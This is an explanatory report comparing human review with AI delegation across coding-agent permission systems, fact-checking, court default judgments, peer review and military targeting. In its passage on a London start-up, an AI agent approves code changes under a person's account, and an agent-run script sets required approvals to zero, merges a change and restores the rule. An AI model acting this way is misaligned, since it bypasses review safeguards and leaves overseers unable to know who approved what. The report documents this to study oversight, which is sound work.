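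OpenAI has a similar system for its own coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Under manual approval, 720 of them would have stopped for a person. A reviewing agent approved 713 of these and refused seven. Codex then found a safer route for four of the seven and stopped to ask about the other three. At eight seconds each, 720 prompts would take people about an hour and a half. Codex would probably have spent much longer waiting for those people, but Trębacz and colleagues report only the number of stops, not how long they lasted.

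Neither company has published start-to-finish times for similar tasks with and without the prompts, which would settle the matter. Auto mode seems very likely to shorten long tasks that run while the developer is away. The gain may be small for a developer who sits at the screen and answers each prompt within seconds.

### Review on paper and in practice

Manual mode is close to full human review in principle, because a person approves most actions that could do harm, but that person may hardly look at them. Out of 1,000 dangerous commands, people as inattentive as the testers would let through 864, and auto mode would let through about 110. A careful reviewer who caught 95% would let through 50, so a company with such a reviewer would let through more than twice as many if it switched to auto mode.

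Anthropic described the early version of auto mode, which had a 17% miss rate, as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high. It still advises developers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Outside tests have found weaknesses in auto mode, and Anthropic has strengthened it in response.

Replacing hurried clicks with a classifier saves reviewers little work, but it can still save time, because even a careless click has to wait until someone is at the keyboard. Prompts that people barely read can delay the agent nearly as much as prompts they study closely, while providing much less protection.

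Developers who carefully review the code that agents write may still approve agents' actions without a close look. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully review most or all agent-written code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. The share was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either, since those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without a close look (70%, compared with 43%). These figures are self-reported, and people seldom overstate their carelessness, so the true shares may be higher.

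Sometimes it is impossible to tell whether a person made the decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes Bashi AI, a London start-up with three engineers that makes credit-analysis software. The company was preparing for a security audit, so it required someone other than the author to approve every change to its main code. Between October 3 and 16, 2026, all 263 changes in the study met this rule. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an AI agent using the account of Manji, the technical lead, and GitHub recorded the approval as Manji's own. In at least 57 of the 71, an agent had also worked on the change.

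Manji decided on some of those 71 changes and let an agent submit the decisions, and left others for the agent to decide, but kept no record of which were which. Agents also had a part in reviewing the other 192 changes. One of the two engineers who approved them had agents read the code and draft the review, then checked the agents' findings and decided.

Agents could also change the rule, because the account they were using had permission to do so. In late September, before the company enforced the rule consistently, a script run by an agent set the number of required approvals to zero, added one change and restored the setting ten seconds later.

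After the company began following the rule, the median time from opening a change to adding it to the code rose from 1 hour to 21.7 hours. Manji cautions that the testing process changed and a backlog built up in the same weeks, so the rule may not be the cause. Still, requiring human approval can delay changes without proving that a person examined the code.

Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and letting only people hold the credentials that count as approval. That would show who approved a request, but not how carefully they had read it. For the most consequential decisions at AI companies, Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals among the real ones and measuring how many the human reviewers reject. Anthropic ran a similar test on its testers. A company that did this with its own reviewers would learn how good its human baseline is.

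## Fact-checking and court default judgments: experiments on who should decide

Once an organisation knows how accurate its reviewers are, it can work out which cases they should decide. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) did this for fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. In the August 2026 version of their study, dividing the statements between AI and people gave better results than having people judge every statement with AI advice, and took less than half the human time. The results for AI advice were more encouraging in an experiment on court judgments, probably because people could check the advice quickly.

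### From people's accuracy to a division of work

The task was to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, gave each statement a score *x*, its estimate of the probability that the statement was true. Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the scores so that, for example, about 70% of the statements with a score of 70% were true.

They then showed people the statements and scores, and recorded how often people were right at each score *x*, which gives a curve *V*(*x*). AI working alone calls a statement true if its score is above 50% and false otherwise, so its chance of being right is *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. AI should decide when that chance is higher than *V*(*x*), and a person should decide otherwise.

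The shape of the curve also determines what to show people. If the curve is convex, meaning it sags in the middle, people do best when they see exact scores. If they saw only the average of two scores, their accuracy would be lower than the average of their accuracies at the two separate scores.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the score they see, not on which other statements AI has already decided. If that holds, one set of measurements is enough to predict the results of any division of the work.

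The table shows a simplified version with three groups of scores. The accuracy figures come from the study, but the number of statements in each group is an estimate that fits the study's published averages.

| AI's score | Statements out of 100 | AI alone is right | People are right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 13 | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 40–68% | 33 | 57% | 64% | People |
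| Above 68% | 54 | 81% | 79% | AI |

If AI judges all 100 statements, it gets about 72 right. People who see each group's average score get about 73 right. If people judge only the middle group and AI judges the rest, together they get about 75 right. The gain in accuracy is small, but people read 33 statements instead of 100.

### Testing five policies

In July 2024, 1,501 American adults judged 30 statements each to provide measurements for the curve. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents per correct answer plus a chance of a larger prize. Under the policy calculated with exact scores, people would judge the statements scoring between 33% and 69%, and AI would judge the rest. In September, 2,000 different people tested this policy and four others.

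| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | No individual scores | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything | One of three rough scores | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything | Exact scores | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides when confident | No individual scores | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides when confident | Exact scores | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
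| AI decides everything | – | 73.3% | None |

The times are averages over all statements and count zero for those that AI decided.

AI advice raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points compared with people working without AI, and saved 8% of their time. Delegation raised accuracy by about six points and saved 59–67%. The most accurate policy combined delegation with exact scores, but showing people the scores added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. An organisation that delegates could therefore leave out the advice with almost no loss of accuracy.

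Under the most accurate policy, people judged about 45% of the statements and spent about 45% as much time as when they judged every statement with exact scores. The share of statements automated here therefore roughly matched the share of time saved.

These figures measure review time. Participants started each statement as soon as they finished the previous one, so there was no queue and the experiment could not measure decision latency.

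The gain from human review also took a lot of time. The most accurate policy beat AI alone by 1.6 percentage points and used 20 seconds of human time per statement, or about 21 minutes for each additional correct answer. Agarwal and colleagues chose the policy for accuracy alone. The cost-based allocation rule described earlier also accounts for review and delay, so it would give AI more of the statements. The two thresholds would also change if wrongly calling a statement false did more harm than wrongly calling it true.

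### Why advice added so little

When AI was confident, people would have done better to follow it, because they were wrong more often than right when they overruled it.

The main reason was people's overconfidence in their own judgment. Of the statements people rated certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they rated certainly true, 16% were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of AI would raise it by only 0.1. Professional radiologists in an earlier study judged their own abilities fairly well but gave AI too little weight. Persuading people to trust AI might therefore help radiologists but would do little for these participants.

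People also put in less effort when AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement with a score of 100% than on one with a score of 50%. Unlike approval fatigue, this drop in effort depended on each statement's score. It is a sensible way to save time, and it seems to have made people's own judgments only slightly less accurate.

Both findings favour delegation. When AI is confident, human review takes time but leaves the answer unchanged if the person agrees, and usually makes it worse if they disagree. When AI is unsure, human review does help, but a score near 50% gives the reviewer little help, so AI's advice is most informative on the statements that AI should decide itself.

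The predictions were fairly accurate. The largest error was for people working without scores, who did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for AI are somewhat easier for people too. A more important limitation is that the participants were amateurs judging politically neutral statements. It might be better to give professional fact-checkers a larger share of the work, and people may respond differently to AI when a claim involves their politics.

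### Better AI and better routing

Because the curve describes people, Agarwal and colleagues could combine it with a newer model's scores without running another experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, was right on 86.4% of statements when it could search the web. People who saw its scores and decided every statement themselves would be right on 83.0%. The best division would leave 13.9% of the statements to people and be right on 86.7% overall.

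With the newer model, full human review with AI advice would therefore be slower and less accurate than AI alone, and the best use of people would raise accuracy by less than half a point. Even that gain is doubtful, because the researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes and found that 12 were statements with a wrong or ambiguous answer in the database. The calculation also assumes that people would respond to Sol's scores as they did to GPT-4o's.

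Part of people's original advantage may have come from the web. They reported using outside sources for 64% of statements, while GPT-4o had none.

Delegation also requires AI confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a wider range of questions, including science problems, long documents and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini alone answered 68.9% correctly. Choosing between its answer and a human answer according to confidence raised accuracy only to 69.3%.

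AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of the questions, so sending exactly those questions to people would have brought accuracy to about 78%. But the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence gave little indication of which questions to send.

Xu and colleagues also tested AI assistance on the questions where AI was least confident. When people saw AI's two most likely answers with explanations, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the 37.7% AI scored alone. Most of the improvement came from questions that AI had answered correctly. On the questions AI got wrong, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

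### Default judgments in Los Angeles

A court may issue a default judgment, a ruling for the claimant, when the defendant does not respond. In debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6% of defendants respond, so the court's review is often the only check on the claim. Staff review up to 30,000 requests a year and spend about four minutes on each, although a typical file has 55 pages.

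Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 default judgments that the court had granted. The court should have refused 4% of them and reduced the amount in 10%, and 32% had errors that the claimant should have corrected first.

The researchers built a tool that checks seven legal requirements, such as whether the debt is recent enough to sue over. For each one, it recommends an answer and shows the supporting passage in the file, but a person still decides.

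To test the tool, they trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without it. Each student had 12 cases and up to ten minutes for each. The analysis covers 408 reviews, 204 from each group, which is about half of the 792 there would be if every student had reviewed all 12 cases.

| Average per requirement | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
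| Time | 49 seconds | 37 seconds | 26% less |
| Accuracy | 88% | 94% | 5.3 points higher |
| Confidence, from 0 to 100 | About 73 | About 75 | 2.2 points higher, possibly due to chance |

Assistance therefore cut the review time for seven requirements by about 90 seconds per case, from nearly six minutes to a little over four. If court staff saved the same proportion of the four minutes they spend on each request, they would save about 500 hours a year on 30,000 requests.

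The actual saving could be smaller, because staff already work faster than either group of students. Staff might instead use the tool to review files more thoroughly in the same four minutes, which may well be better. Each file would also still have to wait for a person to review it, and the experiment did not measure that wait.

The tool helped most when students had to find the answer in a long file. For the date of the last payment, the balance of the debt and the debtor's address, students with AI were 30–34% faster and made at most about half as many mistakes. They could check a quoted passage much faster than they could find it themselves. The fact-checkers saw only a number, with no evidence to check, which probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments.

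There is less evidence on the most serious mistakes. Eleven of the reviewed cases had defects that should have prevented a judgment, and students caught eight of them without AI and nine with it. For claims that asked for too much money, they caught 11 of 18 without AI and 17 of 18 with it.

Even the students without AI were stricter than the court. The court had refused none of the 92 requests in a random sample, although Worledge and colleagues found six with defects that should have prevented a judgment. The students had more time and an explicit checklist, so part of the gain from introducing the tool at the court might come from the checklist alone.

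The tool alone was right on about 93% of requirements, compared with 94% for students using it, a difference that could be due to chance. Letting the tool decide alone might have saved nearly all the review time with little loss of average accuracy. But a wrong clearance could lead a court to take part of someone's wages for a debt they do not owe, and that person is not there to object. As a compromise, staff could review only the requirements that the tool flags, but the experiment did not test this. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court.

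Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial in a Wisconsin bail court. In about half of nearly 1,900 cases, the judge saw a risk score and a recommendation on whether to require cash bail. This AI advice did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following the recommendations alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mainly because more people would have had to post cash bail when they didn't need to.

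That system calculated risk from age and criminal history using a simple formula, so its results are weak evidence about what newer AI could do. But Ben-Michael and colleagues found that a large language model would also have done worse than the judge. A judge can't check whether a defendant will return to court the way they can check whether a document contains a payment date.

### Human judgment on three of ten aspects

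The fact-checking experiment divided whole cases between AI and people. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied a finer division, in which AI assesses every aspect of a case and people assess only a few. They applied this division to peer review, where experts score research papers submitted to a conference or journal.

The data were 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. AI scored each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. A statistical model then combined those scores with human judgments on some of the aspects to predict the paper's average reviewer score.

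To choose the aspects for people, the method estimates

value of a human judgment = (its effect on the final score)² × (its variation that AI cannot predict)

An aspect scores low if it hardly affects the result or if AI already predicts what people will think of it. An aspect can therefore score low even when there is a large gap between AI and people. For example, if AI always scores clarity two points too high, the model can subtract two points without asking anyone.

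For all three AI models tested, the method chose the same three aspects for every paper: whether the evidence supports the claims, originality, and significance. Predictions using GPT-5-mini's scores and human judgments on those three aspects were off by an average of 0.475 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.481 using human judgments on all ten aspects and no AI, and about 0.70 using only AI's aspect scores. AI did far worse when asked directly whether to accept a paper, and recommended accepting 96% of the papers the conference had rejected.

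However, no reviewer assessed only three aspects. Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract a judgment on each aspect from existing reviews. Those reviewers had considered the whole paper, which may have made their judgments on originality, for example, better than those of someone asked only about originality. The extracted judgments also came from the same reviews as the scores they were used to predict. When the researchers predicted other reviewers' scores instead, three aspects still provided 89–95% of the improvement that all ten did.

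The study measures success by agreement with past reviewers, so it cannot show whether the decisions would be good. Aspects that reviewers seldom mention also look unimportant by this measure. Fewer than 4% of reviews discussed ethics, so the method never selected ethics. Tan and colleagues recommend that conferences always require a human judgment on such aspects.

They make no claim about hours saved, because a reviewer has to read the paper regardless of how many aspects they assess. For example, if reading takes three hours and each judgment takes ten minutes, cutting the number of judgments by 70%, from ten to three, would reduce the reviewer's time by only 25%.

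### People with AI against the better of the two

Whether AI assistance looks successful depends heavily on what it is compared with. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In October 2026 the same researchers released *AutoAnalysis*, a larger analysis of newer studies, all using generative AI. Both analyses express differences in standard deviations to combine experiments with different scales.

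| People with AI compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever did better | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

A difference of 0.35 standard deviations would put the average result for people with AI at about the 36th percentile of results for people alone or AI alone, whichever is better.

The fact-checking experiment fits this pattern. People who saw exact scores were right 72.3% of the time, which was better than people alone (68.9%) but slightly worse than AI alone (73.3%). The students in the default-judgment experiment did slightly better than either people alone or AI alone, though their lead over AI was not statistically significant.

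In the 2024 analysis, combining people and AI gave a gain of 0.46 when people alone did better than AI alone, and a loss of 0.54 when AI alone did better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule AI. In one set of experiments, people alone identified birds with 81% accuracy, AI alone with 73%, and people helped by AI with 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, AI alone 73%, and people helped by AI 69%.

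If that explanation is right, assistance will become less useful as AI improves and does better than people on more tasks. Evidence is mixed on whether the pattern is changing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 in the first analysis showed no clear overall gain or loss. The 2026 analysis again found a loss, but only 171 of its 1,955 results came from experiments that had also tested AI alone. For the 2026 analysis, AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples.

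Neither analysis measures waiting time for decisions. The 2026 analysis counts faster completion as better performance, so its averages mix speed with accuracy. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues asked researchers to report completion times more often.

The 2024 result mostly concerns AI assistance, because people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of moderating online comments, notes that assistance does not scale to large numbers of decisions. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but with so few experiments the true effect could be a loss. The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI divided the work, although those experiments may have differed in other ways.

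People may not be the best judges of how to divide work with AI. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), Fügener and colleagues found that AI delegated to people efficiently, but people delegated to AI poorly because they misjudged their own knowledge. This matches the fact-checkers' overconfidence and is a reason to set the routing threshold from measured accuracy instead of letting each reviewer choose. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes having experts grade a sample of AI's answers by the standards they apply to their own work. The organisation then uses the grades to decide which answers it can release without review while keeping the error rate of those answers below a set limit.

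## Air force planning and military targeting: speed measured, quality disputed

Armed forces value fast decisions because the enemy is making decisions too. A plan to attack a ship may be sound when the staff start writing it but useless 20 minutes later because the ship has moved. The US Air Force calls deciding faster than an opponent "decision advantage". In its experiments since 2025, AI has taken under a minute to produce plans that took people 16 to 19 minutes, but the Air Force has published much less about how good the plans were. US forces used AI to help choose real targets in the 2026 war on Iran, where the public evidence on quality is even weaker.

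### Generating, choosing and approving

An attack involves at least three kinds of decision. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, first work out the options, such as which bomber could reach a ship and which tankers and jamming aircraft it would need. Someone then chooses an option, and a commander with the authority to order the strike approves it. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, says a battle manager's job is to "package the options for the general" (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*).

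AI worked mainly on the options, so the experiments tested it as an aid to planners rather than delegating decisions to it. Generating full courses of action is one of 13 steps in producing a plan that forces can carry out, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). If all 13 steps took equally long, making one instant would shorten the process by only about 8%.

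### What the Air Force measured

The Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) is a series of two-week events in Las Vegas. Software teams, mostly from companies the Air Force does not name, build tools for one planning task and test them with battle managers in a simulated conflict. In the first round, crews handled one scenario with their usual equipment and then a similar one with the AI tools.

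Most of the figures come from the Air Force's own publicity. The main sources are *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) for the first round, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* for the second, and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* for the third. The times for the second round come from remarks by Major General Robert Claude in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

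| Round | Task | People alone | With AI | Reported quality with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Decide what actions are possible and permitted | Time not published | One-seventh of the decision time, three times as many valid options | Errors "on par" with people's |
| July 2025 | Match weapons to a target | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Accuracy "on par" with people's |
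| September 2025 | Plan a whole operation | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans workable | Under a minute | 97% of the best tool's plans workable |

The second round alone has produced three different measures of speed. The software was 120 times faster at producing a set of options, according to General Claude's figures, or 400 times faster per option, by Breaking Defense's calculation. Ohlund, however, described the recommendations as "sixteen-fold faster" in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. A sixteenth of the people's 16 minutes is one minute, so Ohlund may have included the time people took to read the options and pick one, but the published accounts do not explain the difference. The official release also reports that the software produced 30 times as many options, although its ten options are only about three times the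 people's three.

Gains were much smaller when the measured time included people's work as well as the software's. The first round's sevenfold gain was in how long people using the tools took to decide. In May 2026, the Air Force linked tools for all three tasks in a larger experiment called MASH. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a team that had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one assignment a week earlier could now finish five or six in that time. That is one person's estimate, and the team had practiced for a week. Practice may also have helped in the first round, because crews used the AI tools on their second scenario. No group did both scenarios without AI, so the effect of practice can't be separated out.

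### Too many options to check

In the second round, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each option would need 50 minutes to read those for one problem. The tools ranked their options for this reason, but the Air Force has not reported how often the top few were sound, which would be the most useful measure of quality.

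If a battle manager spent a minute and a half checking each of ten options, the checking would take 15 minutes and use up almost all the time saved.

Skipping the check would be risky, because the mistakes were hard to spot. General Claude said that the AI's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example that the software might choose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for clouds that would block its sensor. He partly blamed the mistakes on the two-week limit for building the tools, and expected that a person would have to check the options for the foreseeable future.

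The official release on the same round said that the software was about as accurate as people. Both statements can be true if people's plans were often flawed as well. The release also reported that 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid and projected, without a test, that a single correction would have raised this to more than 90%.

### How much the 97% figure shows

The third round seems to address General Claude's concern, since the best tool's plans were workable twice as often as people's. But the comparison favoured the AI in several ways. It compared the best of several tools with typical human performance, and the Air Force has not published the other tools' results. The best tool's developer had also reformatted the briefing material so that the tool could read all of it.

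The human participants, by contrast, were working outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. They had an hour and about 20 pages of new material, and the organisers deliberately put them under pressure. Ohlund described these limits to Breaking Defense and said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. The 48% is therefore probably well below what experienced staff achieve on familiar problems. But a real war may well present staff with unfamiliar problems under pressure, and software that copes with them would be valuable.

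The published accounts of the third round don't identify who judged the plans, how they defined "workable", how many plans they judged, or whether they knew which plans came from AI. Judges who knew might have been too generous or too harsh. The speed figures also conflict. Cutting 19 minutes to under one is a reduction of about 95%, but Ohlund described the tools as "up to 90% faster".

It is also unclear whether the tools had become better at avoiding the kind of mistake General Claude described. The third round's simulation did not fully include weather, and organisers added some of its effects, such as closed airfields, by hand. The task had also changed, so the rise from 70% to 97% does not measure progress on the same test.

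Linking the tools makes high accuracy more important. If each of three tools is right 97% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three are right 91% of the time. If each is right 70% of the time, that figure falls to 34%. The MASH experiment could have measured this, but the Air Force has released no error rates from it. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund described faster decisions as an "initial trend" and said analysis was continuing. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes another DASH round, held in July 2026, but gives no times or shares of workable plans.

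A workable plan can still attack the wrong place. In the second round, for example, crews matched weapons to a target that someone had already identified. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about errors like the one in Minab, where the military was apparently wrong about what the target was.

### A thousand targets in a day

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps military staff plan attacks. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Anthropic's Claude through Maven.

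The war began on February 28, 2026. With Maven's help, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That averages one target every 86 seconds on the first day and about 400 a day after that.

These figures measure throughput. They don't show how long any decision took, or would have taken without Maven, because planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets long before the war. They also don't show how carefully anyone reviewed the targets. If 100 teams had split 1,000 targets and worked the full 24 hours, they could have spent almost two and a half hours on each, while ten teams would have had about 14 minutes. Even if an officer approved every strike, a signature alone is no better evidence of careful review than a click on a permission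 prompt.

### The strike on a school in Minab

One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) puts the number of children killed at 123, and Klare puts the total deaths at more than 170. The school stood next to a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which a Tomahawk missile hit the same day, according to Just Security.

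A preliminary US military inquiry reportedly found that American forces were probably responsible for the Minab school strike and that an outdated entry in the Defense Intelligence Agency's target data caused it. Intelligence officers are supposed to check older entries against newer images or data, The New York Times (2026) reported. Three sources told CNN that the military's target-development software contained repeated warnings to make these checks, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder describes a missed note that identified the site as a school.

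AI's role in the school strike is disputed. O'Connor lists over-reliance on AI among the causes given in press reports, and Outlook India reports that Pentagon investigators found AI-assisted targeting had contributed. But in March, Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited people familiar with the campaign who blamed humans, and officials told reporters that an error by an AI targeting system was unlikely. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

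These accounts overlap. Maven could have worked as designed and still given a high rank to a site that an old record wrongly listed as military. Staff might then have trusted the ranking or lacked the time to look again. To tell these explanations apart, the public would need to know what put the school on the target list, when anyone last checked an image of it, whether the person who approved the strike saw a warning, and how long that person had to decide.

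Pentagon investigators should be able to answer at least some of these questions. Their investigation began in March and has included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had not released them by November 26.

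### When speed is worth the risk

Delay can also kill people. The DASH scenarios included protecting a disabled Navy ship and rerouting aircraft whose home base the enemy had damaged, and in such cases a slow decision may be worse than an imperfect one. People also make terrible mistakes under pressure when no AI is involved. In 1988, the overwhelmed crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

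AI could also give people more time to think. If a commander has 20 minutes to act and software cuts the time needed to prepare options from 19 minutes to one, the time left for judgment rises from one minute to 19. Software can also check thousands of records for signs that a site has changed, more than any staff could check in a day. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want automatic comparisons with public sources such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch. If CNN's sources are right, software in Minab gave a useful warning and people overrode it.

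The main doubt is whether armed forces will use the saved time in this way. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to produce as many targets as possible, leaving operators an "exceedingly small" window for review. Similarly, an office's queue grows again if it automates its easy cases and then cuts staff. Feldstein also doubts that more strikes bring victory closer. By July, the head of Central Command had reportedly told the Pentagon that the command had mostly run out of listed targets in Iran, yet the war continued.

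Speed is also more dangerous when nobody can undo the decision. An engineer at Meta can revert a faulty code change and a visa applicant can apply again, but a strike on a school is permanent. Even an error rate of 0.1%, or one strike like Minab in every 1,000 targets, may therefore be too high.

The case for speed is therefore much stronger for a missile launcher that may drive away within minutes than for a building that has stood for years. Planners can usually wait for a new photograph of a building. The exception is the start of a war, when a delay may let the enemy move people and weapons out of it. That is a real military disadvantage, but planners who choose the date of an attack can often check fixed sites beforehand. A sensible rule might block any strike on a fixed site with an old record until someone has checked a recent image, and not let staff override the block to save time.

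The available evidence does not show whether AI has made targeting more or less accurate overall. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, argues that no evidence shows Maven's AI reduced harm. In one of Shabibi's cases, a 2019 raid in Syria, the AI detected a vehicle that people had missed, and a commander ordered an attack on it. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected the survivor's claim. A rise in civilian deaths after AI was introduced would not prove that AI caused it, because the number and type of strikes may also have changed.

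No published study compares the error rate of fast, AI-assisted targeting with that of slower human review. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, because then nobody can tell whether the tools help. The Air Force could safely run part of the comparison in a future DASH round. It could put outdated records among simulated targets, randomly assign crews more or less time, with or without AI, and count how many outdated records each crew caught.
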